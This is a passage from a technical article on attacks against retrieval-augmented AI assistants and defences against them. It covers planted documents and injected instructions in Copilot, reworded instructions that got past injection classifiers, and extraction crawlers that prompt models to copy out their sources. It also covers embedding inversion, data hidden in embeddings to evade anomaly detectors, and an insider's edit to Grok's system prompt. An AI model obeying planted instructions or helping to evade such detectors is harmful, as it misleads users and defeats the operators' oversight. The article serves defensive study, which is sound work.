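The effects last longest when victims save the false answers. The director may paste Copilot's answer into a planning memo and save it in SharePoint. Copilot then indexes the memo, and the next person who asks about sales gets Eve's figures from a document with the director's name on it. Eve can then delete her report, and the false figures will remain as long as the memo does. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe this chain, and they ran the fourth attack after the first to confirm that the attacks can be combined. They did not measure how far false figures spread through a working company, which would depend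 on how often people save an assistant's answers.

The researchers trace the attacks to three causes. First, the language model has no access control of its own, so it cannot apply a different security rule to each piece of text, and the researchers knew of no working system that adds this. Second, the model receives instructions and documents together. An assistant that ignored every instruction in a document would be safer but less useful, since a company might ask it to summarise sales by following the steps in an internal guide. Third, Copilot refreshes its stored index only at intervals, because real-time updates would slow its answers and take more computing power.

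### What has changed since 2024

No one seems to have published a repeat of the five attacks on a current version of Copilot, so it is uncertain how many still work. Microsoft has a classifier that looks for instructions aimed at the assistant, and it should catch sentences like Eve's. EchoLeak and ReLeak got past it in 2025 and 2026 with reworded instructions. An insider could do the same, and could test the wording more easily because the company already gives them access to the assistant.

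One phrasing that RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested described the other documents as outdated, which is close to the method CorruptRAG later used. The CorruptRAG attack kept working when the prompt warned the generator about injected instructions. The newer models in the DenialRAG tests still followed a direct injection in a third to nearly all cases, so a company would be unwise to assume that the problem went away with the 2024 model.

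The time limits may well have changed too, since they come from Microsoft's 2024 refresh schedule, which Microsoft can change at any time. A product that rebuilds its index once a night could keep a deleted document for most of a day.

### Sabotage that companies have confirmed

Two AI companies have said publicly that someone on the inside interfered with their systems. Neither case involved a planted document.

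In October 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. According to rumours on Chinese social media, the interference had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said the interference had affected one team's research project, but not its commercial products or main language models. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The size of the claim suggests that the company considered the harm substantial, though much smaller than rumoured. ByteDance did not confirm the technical details, which came from anonymous posts.

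The second case is closer to retrieval. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person, but said the change had circumvented its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

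Three months earlier, users had found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. An instruction like that controls which sources reach the answer without requiring anyone to delete them from the web, which would have been impossible.

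Both companies were describing their own failures, and no outside investigator has publicly confirmed either account. The basic facts are probably reliable, because a company has little reason to invent sabotage by its own staff. Their statements about the extent of the damage and who knew of a change deserve more doubt.

Users noticed the May change to Grok within hours because the replies were so strange. A prompt edit that shifted answers slightly, and only on the relevant subject, could have lasted much longer. Mandiant's cases suggest that a careful insider can stay in place for months. Insiders accounted for 6% of the 2025 intrusions for which Mandiant knew the way in, and most were North Korean IT workers who had got jobs under false or stolen identities. The median time to discovery was 122 days, and several stayed for more than a year.

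### The insider and the thief

An insider pays nothing for access and knows things that a thief has to find out, such as which page the assistant uses for leave questions and who would notice a change. The main cost is the risk of being identified. A simple way to compare the two is

expected cost = price of access + P(identified) × loss if identified

If an employee has a 10% chance of getting caught and would lose $200,000 in salary and legal costs, the expected cost is $20,000, even though the login was free. A thief in another country who pays $6,400 for a login and has a 1% chance of the same loss has an expected cost of $8,400. The probabilities and the loss are invented, and the result depends on them. The thief's figure also assumes that the first login bought can reach the right documents. If only one in four can, the thief would spend about $25,600 on logins alone, on average.

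The change log shows whose account made each change, so it is more useful against insiders than against credential thieves. The company can interview the account's owner, search their laptop and take them to court. But if someone stole the credentials, the company may spend days questioning an innocent employee before it looks for an intruder. Guilty employees can also claim that somebody stole their password, so the company needs records of the device and location behind each login as well.

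Some attacks fall between credential theft and insider abuse. Mandiant found criminals bribing employees and contractors for their logins, so changes the criminals make appear under a real insider's name. Attackers usually have to pay for access, but the company pays the North Korean workers a salary while they have it, and the name in the logs may belong to someone who never worked there.

### Limiting what each role can do

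Three ordinary controls cover most of these roles, though none covers all of them. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the rights its work requires. Two-person review means a change takes effect only after a second person approves it. Document signing attaches a cryptographic code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so a program can check whether anyone has altered the text since it was signed.

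| Role | Least privilege | Two-person review | Signed documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee | Keeps them out of official folders | Impractical for every file | Lets the assistant prefer signed pages to their files |
| Knowledge-base editor | Limits them to one subject | Strong | Weak, if the editor holds the key |
| Service account or connector | Strong | Useful for changes to its rights | Strong |
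| Database administrator | Limited, because the job needs broad rights | Useful for planned changes | Strong for text, but misses altered embeddings |
| Training engineer | Can separate data, training and release | Strong, if the release system enforces it | Shows altered data, but not data that was false from the start |

Least privilege works best for service accounts, because a program's needs are predictable. The connector that reads SharePoint doesn't need to write to it, and the part of the system that answers questions only has to read the index. Mandiant recommends a separate credential for each integration, with only the rights it needs, and tokens that expire quickly or work only from approved devices. With those limits, the Drift thieves would have had less to export and less time to do it. Ordinary employees are harder to restrict. Eve only needed to create and share a file, and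 a company can't take that ability away from its staff. It can limit the assistant to one controlled folder for questions about sales, but the assistant will then miss useful documents elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine lists similar advice from the ConfusedPilot researchers, including limits on who can upload or change the documents that an assistant uses.

Review works best where changes are few and important, as with system prompts, official policies and training data. It also helps against stolen credentials because the thief then needs two accounts, although a thief with a domain admin's login may be able to take over both. The usual weakness is that people can bypass the review process, as someone did at xAI. A rule that people can bypass will stop mistakes more reliably than sabotage, so the publishing system should block each change until a second person has approved it. Reviewers also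 need to see the same text the generator will receive. If they see only a formatted page, they will approve any invisible paragraph in the file along with the visible text.

Any change to a signed text invalidates its signature, even one as small as the altered tax deduction in the RAGShield study, which barely moved the embedding. The signature has to cover the source label, the reading permissions and the date as well as the text. Otherwise a database administrator could put signed text under a false label, or restore last year's handbook with its genuine signature. Signatures on individual documents don't reveal deletions, because a missing page has no signature to check. The publisher can therefore also sign a list of all current documents, and the system can check the index against it. To guard against altered embeddings, the operator has to recompute them from the signed text.

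None of this helps against an editor who puts a valid signature on a false page. According to Mohanty and colleagues, RAGShield addresses this by checking the figures in a document against a register compiled from several sources, so an editor would have to change all of those sources to get a false figure accepted. This works better for tax deductions, which appear in many places, than for a company's leave policy, which may appear in only one.

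## Reading private documents out through queries and embeddings

Reviews and signatures protect documents from being changed, but they don't stop attackers who only want to read them. Reading them doesn't require write access. Each answer from an assistant reveals a little of its document collection, and an attacker who obtains the stored embeddings may be able to work out the text behind them.

### Emptying a collection with questions

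Each question retrieves only the k pieces closest to it, so a user can work through the collection by repeatedly moving to new subjects. The EchoLeak researchers planted a document full of instructions, but this attack doesn't need one. The collection may be the most valuable part of a paid legal or medical assistant, since a competitor can rent the same language model.

Researchers measure progress by coverage, the share of the collection D that the retriever has fetched at least once after B questions:

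coverage = |R(q₁, D) ∪ … ∪ R(q_B, D)| / |D|

Each question adds at most k documents, so coverage cannot exceed B × k / |D|. With k = 10, a thousand questions can reach at most 10,000 documents. That is ten times the size of the 1,000-document collections in the tests below, but only 1% of a million-document collection. The percentages in those tests are therefore a poor guide to coverage of a large company's index.

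Coverage also counts a document as reached even if the answer used only one sentence of it. A stricter measure, the extraction rate, is the share of passages that the attacker reconstructs almost word for word.

### A crawler that looks for gaps

*Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RAGCrawler, an attack by an ordinary user who sees only the system's answers and knows roughly what the collection is about. The attacker's own language model turns each answer into entries in a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them. In a technical support collection, the graph might contain fixes for a replication fault and a login fault but none for a storage fault, so the next question is how to fix the storage fault. The program prioritises subjects that have recently produced new facts and those with few links so far. Its questions contain no suspicious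 commands and read like a customer's.

RAGCrawler was tested on 1,000 documents from each of four public collections of scientific and medical text, using four generators and k set to 10. After 1,000 questions, its average coverage was 66.8%, with individual results from 46.5% to 84.4%. IKEA, an earlier method that builds questions from keywords in previous answers, reached 46.1%. RAGThief, which continues from text it has already extracted, reached 9.6%. An attacker who didn't know the subject could ask the assistant about it first. With Llama as the generator, RAGCrawler's average coverage was 65% with this approach, compared with 69% when the attacker already knew the subject.

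Yao and colleagues also prove that an attacker who always picks the question expected to reveal the most new documents will reach at least 63% as many documents as the best possible strategy. The proof assumes the attacker can calculate this expected number. RAGCrawler has to estimate it from the growth of its graph, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to RAGCrawler.

The defences they tested did little. Some systems have a language model rewrite each question to clarify it and remove hostile intent, but doing so raised average coverage from 69% to 74%, probably because clearer questions retrieve more relevant documents. A detector that judged questions one at a time flagged 1.07% of them. Retrieving fewer documents helped more. On the hardest collection, coverage after 1,000 questions was about 28% when the system retrieved 5 documents per question and over 60% when it retrieved 20.

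Yao and colleagues used the stolen material to build copies of three of the assistants, but the copies could only partly replace the originals. They answered between 38% and 53% of the test questions and declined the rest.

### Copying passages word for word

*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who wants the passages themselves and knows nothing about the collection's subject, its size or the models behind it. The attacker's program takes a passage it has already extracted and swaps words until the embedding, computed with the attacker's own model, is far from those it has already seen. It then sends the altered passage as a question, along with an instruction to reproduce whatever the retriever fetched. The altered text doesn't have to make sense, because it only needs to lead the retriever to new passages.

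Coşğun and colleagues tested five systems, each with 1,000 passages, on their own machines. They then repeated the tests with Llama Guard 3, a model that screens questions and answers for unsafe content.

| Collection | Generator | k | Questions | Recovered | Recovered with guard | Questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical passages | Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 2,000 | 69.7% | 58.0% | 16.7% |
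| Wikipedia passages | Phi-3.5-mini | 5 | 2,000 | 68.5% | 50.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed subjects | Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 2,000 | 79.3% | 75.3% | 10.8% |
| COVID-19 papers | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 1,000 | 92.1% | 91.8% | 6.7% |
| Scientific papers | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 1,000 | 96.9% | 96.3% | 1.2% |

On the scientific papers, the attack needed 1.03 questions per recovered passage. A passage counts as recovered if its word-overlap score is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a fairly loose standard. The generators are also small, and larger commercial models may refuse to copy out their sources. In Yao and colleagues' tests, RAGThief, which also relies on open instructions, extracted nothing from GPT-4o mini.

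The guard seems to have blocked exchanges mostly because of the passages' subject rather than the theft. It labelled about half of the blocked exchanges on the Wikipedia collection as hate, and most of those on the biomedical collection as specialised advice. It would probably also block some honest questions about the same passages, but Coşğun and colleagues didn't measure that.

They also ran RAGCrawler on the same five systems, with 1,000 questions each. It covered 38% to 84% of the documents but reproduced at most 1% of them nearly word for word, while SNAPRAG reproduced 50% to 97%. The facts without the wording may be enough for a thief who wants to run a rival assistant, though not for one who wants to republish a licensed manual.

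The rankings of these attacks are less certain than they look. On the COVID-19 papers, RAGThief's coverage was 13% in Yao and colleagues' main test and 86% in Coşğun and colleagues' test, although Coşğun's team meant to replicate Yao's set-up. It is unclear why the results differ, and the difference is far larger than the lead either team reports for its own method.

### What a query budget costs

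Yao and colleagues report that Google's Vertex AI Search costs $20 per 1,000 requests. RAGCrawler needed 568 to 4,040 questions to cover 70% of a 1,000-document collection, which would cost about $11 to $81 at that price. Running the attacker's own language model added less than a dollar.

Coşğun and colleagues instead priced the tokens that SNAPRAG used to extract half of each collection, at the rates of 12 October 2026.

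| Price list | Cost of extracting about 500 passages |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct Lite | $0.17–0.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $6.69–12.07 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $33.45–60.34 |

The token counts come from runs on the small models, so the table shows what the same traffic would cost on GPT-6 but not whether the attack would work there. If the assistant is free or the attacker is an employee, the operator pays these charges. The attacker still needs some computing power, since each of these runs took 22 to 27 hours on two graphics processors, one of which ran the target system.

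If the number of questions grew in proportion to the collection's size, RAGCrawler would need between 57,000 and 404,000 questions to cover 70% of a collection of 100,000 documents. At Google's price, they would cost about $1,100 to $8,100, which is still cheap for a valuable collection. But if the operator limited each account to 1,000 questions a day, the crawl would take a single account 57 to 404 days. A daily limit is therefore likely to deter an attacker more than the price does, unless the attacker can open many accounts.

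Yao and colleagues recommend analysing a user's whole series of questions, because each one looks harmless by itself, but they haven't tested this. The operator has a record of the documents that the retriever fetched for each account, and could use it to look for accounts that have fetched most of the collection, which few honest employees would ever need.

### Keeping tenants apart

A crawler can collect only what the retriever will fetch for its account, so access boundaries between customers or departments (called tenants) limit the damage. When tenants share an index, the developer can enforce these boundaries during the search or after it.

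If a system filters after the search, it retrieves the k closest chunks from all tenants' documents, and the application then discards those the user isn't allowed to see. Other tenants' text has already left the database by then, so one bug in the application can pass it to the generator.

Filtering afterwards also loses results. Suppose that 20 tenants keep the same number of similar documents in one index, and k is 5. The chance that none of the five closest pieces belongs to the tenant who is asking is

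(19/20)⁵ ≈ 0.77

so the assistant would find nothing about three times in four. The developer could fetch 100 pieces to end up with about five usable ones, but that sends even more of other tenants' text through the application. A hostile tenant could also upload many documents on one subject to crowd a rival's out of the results before the filter runs.

If the database applies the restriction during the search, it ranks only the pieces that the user may see. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) simulated both designs with 1,000 queries. Filtering in the application leaked another tenant's documents in 0.2% of queries, while filtering in the database leaked none. The leaks came from simulated bugs in the filter, so the 0.2% is not an estimate of how often real systems leak. In their tests, a typical search limited by tenant and category took 0.46 milliseconds with filtering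 in the database and 1.77 milliseconds with filtering in the application.

Budigi and Sirigiri go too far in calling their database query correct by construction, because the restriction is a line in the query that the application sends, and a programmer can leave it out. A rule stored in the database, known as row-level security, is safer because it applies to every query. Even then, the application has to tell the database correctly who is asking. A separate index for each tenant avoids most of these problems but takes more work to run.

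### Turning embeddings back into text

An attacker who copies the database bypasses the assistant's permissions. To do this, the attacker needs more than an ordinary user's login, for example a stolen database key, a backup, or a server left open to the internet. Many databases store the text beside each embedding, so the attacker can read it directly. But some companies keep only the embeddings because they believe nobody can turn them back into text, and embeddings can also remain after someone deletes the documents.

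An embedding has ample room for detail. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers, which occupy 6,144 bytes at four bytes each, while a short sentence occupies about 80. The model also has to give slightly different embeddings to texts with slightly different meanings, so much of the wording affects the numbers.

Embedding inversion means finding a text x̂ whose embedding E(x̂) is close to a stolen embedding e. An attacker with access to the same embedding model can check any guess, although there is no simple formula for running E backwards. Vec2Text, which Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses one trained model to make a first guess and another to correct it. As *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) explains, the second model receives the guess, its embedding, the stolen embedding and the difference between the two embeddings.

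In the earlier three-number example, the handbook piece had the embedding (3, 2, 1). If the first guess is a sentence about sick pay with the embedding (2, 0, 1), the difference is (1, 2, 0). The correcting model has learned from millions of examples which changes of wording tend to reduce such a difference. It rewrites the guess, computes the new embedding and repeats the process.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, report that the original system recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in its best setting. They trained the same kind of attack on two commercial embedding models and on GTR-base, an older open model. The table shows how often the attack exactly recovered texts of 60 to 80 characters, ignoring capitalization, with 800 texts in each row.

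| Kind of text | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

Much of the drop since 2023 probably comes from the set-up, because GTR-base was one of the models in the original work and has the lowest rates here. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and used a narrower search. These rates therefore don't show that embeddings have become safer.

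The high rate for health-related instructions may also be misleading. Many of them follow a stock pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease, so a language model could guess part of the wording without the embedding. The study includes no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of the rate is due to guessing.

When the attack didn't recover a text exactly, it often came close. Average similarity to the original was above 87 out of 100 for every kind of prose, but a sentence could still score well with a wrong name or number, such as eight weeks of leave instead of sixteen. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often the attack got such details right. They also didn't test pieces of a few hundred words, which are common in an index and probably much harder to recover exactly.

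Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. An attacker needs to train it only once for each embedding model and can then use it on any database built with that model. Elaasar and Lopes recommend protecting stored embeddings as strictly as the text they came from, which seems right even at the lower rates in the table.

### Hiding data inside embeddings

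An embedding can also carry information that was never in its document. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) considers an engineer at a company that scans outgoing files for confidential text. The engineer can add documents to an index and read its backups. They encode a secret in slight changes to the embeddings of harmless documents, then recover it from a backup. The scanner misses the secret because it checks documents, not embeddings. Unlike the other attacks in this section, this one needs write access.

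If the backup also contains the secret document's text, the engineer could copy it. Wanger replies that a bulk export attracts attention, while altered embeddings look like ordinary data. The method makes most sense when the backup doesn't hold the secret in readable form.

Wanger studied six variants. Four change the numbers directly, by adding random noise, rotating the embedding, rescaling it or shifting every embedding by the same amount. A fifth combines these changes, and the sixth splits the content between several embedding models. He tested whether two standard programs for finding unusual data could detect the direct changes. The scores below give the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen altered embedding as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

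| Change | Similarity to the original | Isolation Forest | One-Class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rotation | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rescaling | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Weak noise | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Medium noise | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Strong noise | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The detectors caught the shift and all but the weakest noise. They missed rescaling, which can carry very little data. A combination of methods was about as detectable as its most detectable part. Splitting content between models alters no embedding, so these detectors can't catch it. The test used only 27 embeddings for training and 41 for testing.

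Rotation is the most useful variant for an attacker. It turns pairs of numbers through chosen angles, and each angle encodes part of the secret. An embedding of 3,072 numbers has 1,536 pairs, and at 10 bits per pair it can hold

1,536 × 10 = 15,360 bits = 1,920 bytes

Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* reports this ceiling and that the detectors missed rotation in every combination of model and text. Both come from Wanger's results but apply to different settings. On real OpenAI embeddings, the One-Class SVM scored about 0.6 when each embedding carried 64 bytes, about 0.9 at 256 bytes and 1.00 at 512. At 1,920 bytes, an embedding no longer resembles the original at all, so searches stop finding the document.

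The detector improved with more training data, scoring between 0.83 and 0.92 even at 64 bytes when trained on 6,705 clean embeddings from another model. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has to store less than 64 bytes in each embedding, so a report of 40,000 characters would need more than 625 embeddings. That is feasible in a large index, but slow compared with copying a file. However, Help Net Security notes that attackers who knew exactly how the detectors worked could evade them completely.

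Wanger's proposed defence, VectorPin, signs each embedding together with a fingerprint of its source text and the name of the model that produced it. Even a small later change to the embedding invalidates the signature. This would also expose the administrator who overwrites the handbook's embedding but leaves its text alone, which a signature on the text wouldn't detect. But VectorPin can't help if someone alters the embedding before the system signs it. The attacker Wanger describes is an engineer who can write to the ingestion process, so the company has to sign embeddings in a step that the engineer can't change.

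## Detecting planted content

Signing embeddings lets an operator detect changes made after the system stored them, but not planted documents, which were already false when they arrived. To catch a planted document, an operator has to notice something odd about its text, its retrieval ranking, the answers it leads to, or the account that added it.

### One planted document in a million

A detector can miss planted documents, and it can flag honest ones. In a large index the false alarms are often the bigger problem, because nearly every document is honest. Suppose an index holds a million documents, one of them planted, and a detector always catches planted documents but also flags 1% of honest ones. The number of false alarms is then

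999,999 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

and only about one flagged document in 10,000 is the planted one. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need more than eight 40-hour weeks to read them all.

In general, if b is the share of documents that are planted, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate, then

P(planted, given flagged) = (c × b) / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

If one document in a million is planted (b), raising the detection rate c from 0.9 to 1 makes almost no practical difference to the share of flagged documents that are planted. For even half of the flagged documents to be planted, the false positive rate f would have to fall to about one in a million, far below the rates in the tests described here.

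Checking fewer documents is usually easier. If 2,000 new documents arrive each day and the operator screens only those, a 1% false-positive rate means 20 false alarms a day. If a user reports a wrong answer for which the system retrieved five passages, the operator only has to check those five.

### Screening documents on arrival

The simplest check at ingestion is where a document came from. An operator can accept only approved sources, but this fails when strangers can write on an approved site or a trusted editor is the attacker. The operator can also look for suspicious wording, as Mohanty and colleagues do in the first layer of TriShieldRAG. This layer gives each document three scores from 0 to 1:

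- The repetition score rises if the text uses few different words, or if one word makes up more than 12% of it.
- The pattern score adds 0.5 if the text contains a target question word for word, 0.4 if it is short and includes a question-like sentence, and 0.3 if it uses a stock phrase such as "verified records".
- The outlier score measures how far the document's embedding lies from the centre of the collection.

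The system blocks a document if its combined score reaches 0.5. In the tests, the outlier score was always zero because the software never calculated the centre, so the higher of the other two scores determined whether a document was blocked.

A planted passage that opens with the employee's exact question about parental leave would score at least 0.5, and the system would block it. This check worked well against PoisonedRAG, whose black-box texts all begin with the target question. The full defence cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1% on Natural Questions, almost entirely because of this check, and from 89% to 10% on HotpotQA.

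Mohanty and colleagues then removed the question from each planted text and gave the text an ordinary title, leaving the false passage unchanged. The pattern score fell to zero, the repetition score was between 0.10 and 0.31, and the screening step blocked none of the 500 documents on any of three collections. Removing the question weakened the attack somewhat. Without any defence, its success rate fell from 79% to 56% on Natural Questions, though it was still 86% on HotpotQA.

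Even the original result slightly overstates how well screening would work in a live system, which would need a list of the questions an attacker might target, perhaps taken from past queries. The study also doesn't measure how many legitimate documents the screening step would block. A company's FAQ page seems likely to be one of them, because it is full of exact questions and short answers.

### Why a fluent falsehood is harder to catch than an instruction

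An instruction to the model is usually out of place in the document that contains it. A leave policy, for example, would not normally tell readers to ignore other documents, so a classifier can flag such a sentence without any information about leave. EchoLeak and ReLeak showed that attackers can disguise instructions, but the disguised text still has to get the model to do something, and a classifier can look for that.

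A false paragraph that gives parental leave as eight weeks has the same grammar, vocabulary and purpose as a true one that gives it as sixteen. Mohanty and colleagues point out that the false paragraph's only defect is that it is false, which no statistic about its wording can measure. Perplexity filters, which also failed in the tests on deep-research agents, can do worse than guessing. The researchers cite the original PoisonedRAG tests, in which such a filter rated a planted text as more suspicious than a clean one only 25% of the time on Natural Questions and 12% on MS-MARCO.

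To recognise the false figure, the operator needs another source that gives the right one. Even then, a contradiction doesn't show which text is wrong. If the company had cut leave to eight weeks, its new handbook page would contradict the older pages in the index, just as a planted page would.

### Suspicious patterns in retrieval

Some detectors ignore the text and examine how the retriever ranks it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested two that use only the similarity scores of the five retrieved passages. One measures a gap between the scores, and the other measures their spread. They ran 500 clean questions through the system and set each detector's threshold so that about 1% of clean questions would exceed it. They then attacked the system with PoisonedRAG texts. The system declined to answer any question that exceeded the threshold.

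| Collection | Planted passages per question | Caught by the gap | Caught by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 59 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 0 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 32 of 64 | 36 of 64 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 1 of 92 | 1 of 92 |

Each total is the number of answers, out of 100, that contained the attacker's claim. A single planted passage that repeats the question probably scores well above the genuine passages, so it stands out. When planted passages fill all five places, their scores are similar and none stands out. An attacker can therefore evade these detectors by planting more text. The gap detector failed in the same way when Dahal and Xiong used a different generator.

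How well a detector works also depends on what else is in the index. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) used two collections, one of Wikipedia articles and one of posts from a computer security forum, and planted documents in both on topics such as bypassing logins. The table gives each detector's best F1 score, which combines the share of planted documents it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

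| What the detector looks for | Wikipedia | Security forum |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| An embedding far from the collection's centre | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Documents that keep appearing together | 0.182 | 0.003 |
| Documents retrieved mainly for sensitive questions | 0.632 | 0.171 |

Words such as "bypass" and "injection" are rare in an encyclopedia but normal on a security forum, where they don't help identify planted text. A company that tests a detector on Wikipedia may therefore greatly overestimate how well it will work on the company's own technical manuals.

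The best of the four detectors examines a document's behaviour over time. The operator first sorts past questions into sensitive and ordinary ones, then calculates for each document d

QPD(d) = S(d) / (S(d) + O(d))

where S(d) and O(d) are how often the retriever fetched the document for sensitive and ordinary questions. A score near 1 means that the document appears almost only when someone asks a sensitive question, as an attacker might want. A genuine guide to emergency logins could score just as high.

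With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, this detector caught 66.7% of the planted documents on Wikipedia, but only 16.7% on the security forum. Thornton estimates about ten false alarms a day on Wikipedia and seven on the forum. These numbers equal the rate multiplied by the size of each collection, so they seem to assume that every document is checked once a day. In an index of a million documents, the same rate would produce 100 false alarms each time the whole index is checked. A small team could review that many, but the detector would still miss most planted documents in technical material.

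Thornton calls the detection results exploratory, and they may rest on as few as six planted documents, two for each of three scenarios. The results are also not fully consistent. The search for rare words reportedly caught two-thirds of the planted documents on the security forum, with 68 false alarms. Those figures would give an F1 score of at least 0.05, five times the best score reported for that search.

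Thornton also tested hybrid retrieval, which adds a keyword-matching score to the usual similarity score, as a possible way to keep planted documents out of the results. On the security forum, an attack tuned only for embeddings got both planted documents into the top five in 38% of 50 trials with ordinary retrieval, and in none with hybrid retrieval. When the attacker also tuned the text for keywords, the retriever returned both documents in all 25 trials.

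The paper describes hybrid retrieval as limiting this second attack to a 20% to 44% success rate, but those figures count only attacks whose documents also rarely appeared for ordinary questions. By that stricter measure, the original attack on ordinary retrieval succeeded 6% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the second attack used a sample of only 2,000 documents, but hybrid retrieval doesn't seem to protect much against an attacker who expects it. It would probably do little against PoisonedRAG either, because a text that contains the whole question also matches its keywords.

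### Three models reading the same evidence

If a planted passage reaches the generator, the system can still check whether it agrees with the other evidence. TriShieldRAG's second layer gives each retrieved document a trust score:

trust = 0.45 × source label + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × similarity to the question

Consistency measures how many words a document shares with the other retrieved documents, and the system drops any document that scores below 0.35. In the third layer, three models from different companies read the remaining documents, and the system accepts an answer if at least two of them agree. If no two agree, it drops the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and takes a final vote. This can require six model calls for one question.

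Once the attacker got past the screening step, these two layers gave no measurable protection. The attack succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions, compared with 56% without any defence, and on 85% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 86%. The test favoured the defence, since the planted documents were labelled as coming from an untrusted source.

To see why, Mohanty and colleagues fixed the number of planted documents among the five that the models received. They ran 100 questions at each number.

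| Planted documents | Attack success | Agreement between models | Questions on which the system dropped a true document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The models came from different companies, but they all read the same false evidence, and they agreed most when nearly all their answers were wrong. Planted texts written to support one claim also share more words with each other than independent documents usually do, so they get higher consistency scores. Planted documents began to look more consistent than honest ones once they made up about 21% of the retrieved set on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. When the models then disagreed, the system removed the least trusted document, which was often the true one.

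Even without an attack, the system discarded a true document on 11 of 100 questions because the models had phrased the same fact differently.

### One answer from each passage

RobustRAG, the voting defence from the DenialRAG tests, avoids this problem because the model reads the passages separately or in small groups. Mohanty and colleagues consider this design better founded than their own because it gives a provable limit on how many corrupted passages the system can tolerate.

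A simple vote shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose each of the k retrieved passages produces one answer, and before the attack the right answer gets r votes and the most popular wrong one gets w. An attacker who gets m passages into the top k can add m votes for the wrong answer and displace at most m passages that supported the right one. The right answer still wins if

r − m > w + m, or r − w > 2m

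In the parental-leave example, all five passages give sixteen weeks, so r = 5 and w = 0, and the vote is safe against two planted passages whatever they say, even if they contain instructions. RobustRAG combines answers in a more elaborate way, but its guarantee also depends on limiting how many of the retrieved passages the attacker controls.

The limit is often very low. If only two of the five passages address the question and the other three produce no answer, r − w is 2, and the guarantee doesn't cover even one planted passage. Having so few relevant passages was common on Natural Questions in the CorruptRAG study. PoisonedRAG's five planted texts exceed any limit when k is 5. The vote also assumes that a single passage can answer the question, which isn't true if one document names the employee's office and another gives that office's leave rules.

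Dahal and Xiong adapted the keyword-based version of RobustRAG, which they call KeywordAgg, and tested how often it loses correct answers on 200 clean questions from each collection. Another language model judged the answers. On Natural Questions, the judge could mark the defended answer for 73 of the questions that the undefended system had answered correctly. KeywordAgg lost the right answer on 17 of them (23%). On HotpotQA, it lost 5 of 64 (8%). These are rough estimates, because the judge's verdicts were often uncertain and matched a human's on correctness in only 50 of 98 cases. Answering from five passages separately also takes at least five model calls instead of one.

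### Reading the model's activations

An operator who runs the model on their own computers can examine its activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process text. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on these activations.

To build one detector, researchers attacked their own system with known methods and recorded the activations for the last token of each prompt, across all layers. They labelled each record by whether the model then gave a correct or a poisoned answer, and trained a small neural network to place records with the same label close together. To check a new answer, the detector finds the most similar record in a labelled reference set and copies its label.

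On Natural Questions, with five models from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 13B, this detector caught 98% to 99% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.6% to 1.9% of correct ones. If one answer in 10,000 were poisoned, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms for each real one, so the detector would be more useful for choosing which answers to check again than for blocking them.

All of these models are old by 2026 standards, and the method needs access to a model's activations, which companies that rent a model over the internet normally don't get. Tan and colleagues also trained the detector to separate poisoned answers from correct ones. A wrong answer caused by an outdated page belongs to neither group, and its activations might well resemble those of a poisoned answer, because the model is repeating false information from a document in both cases.

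### What a count of blocked attacks can hide

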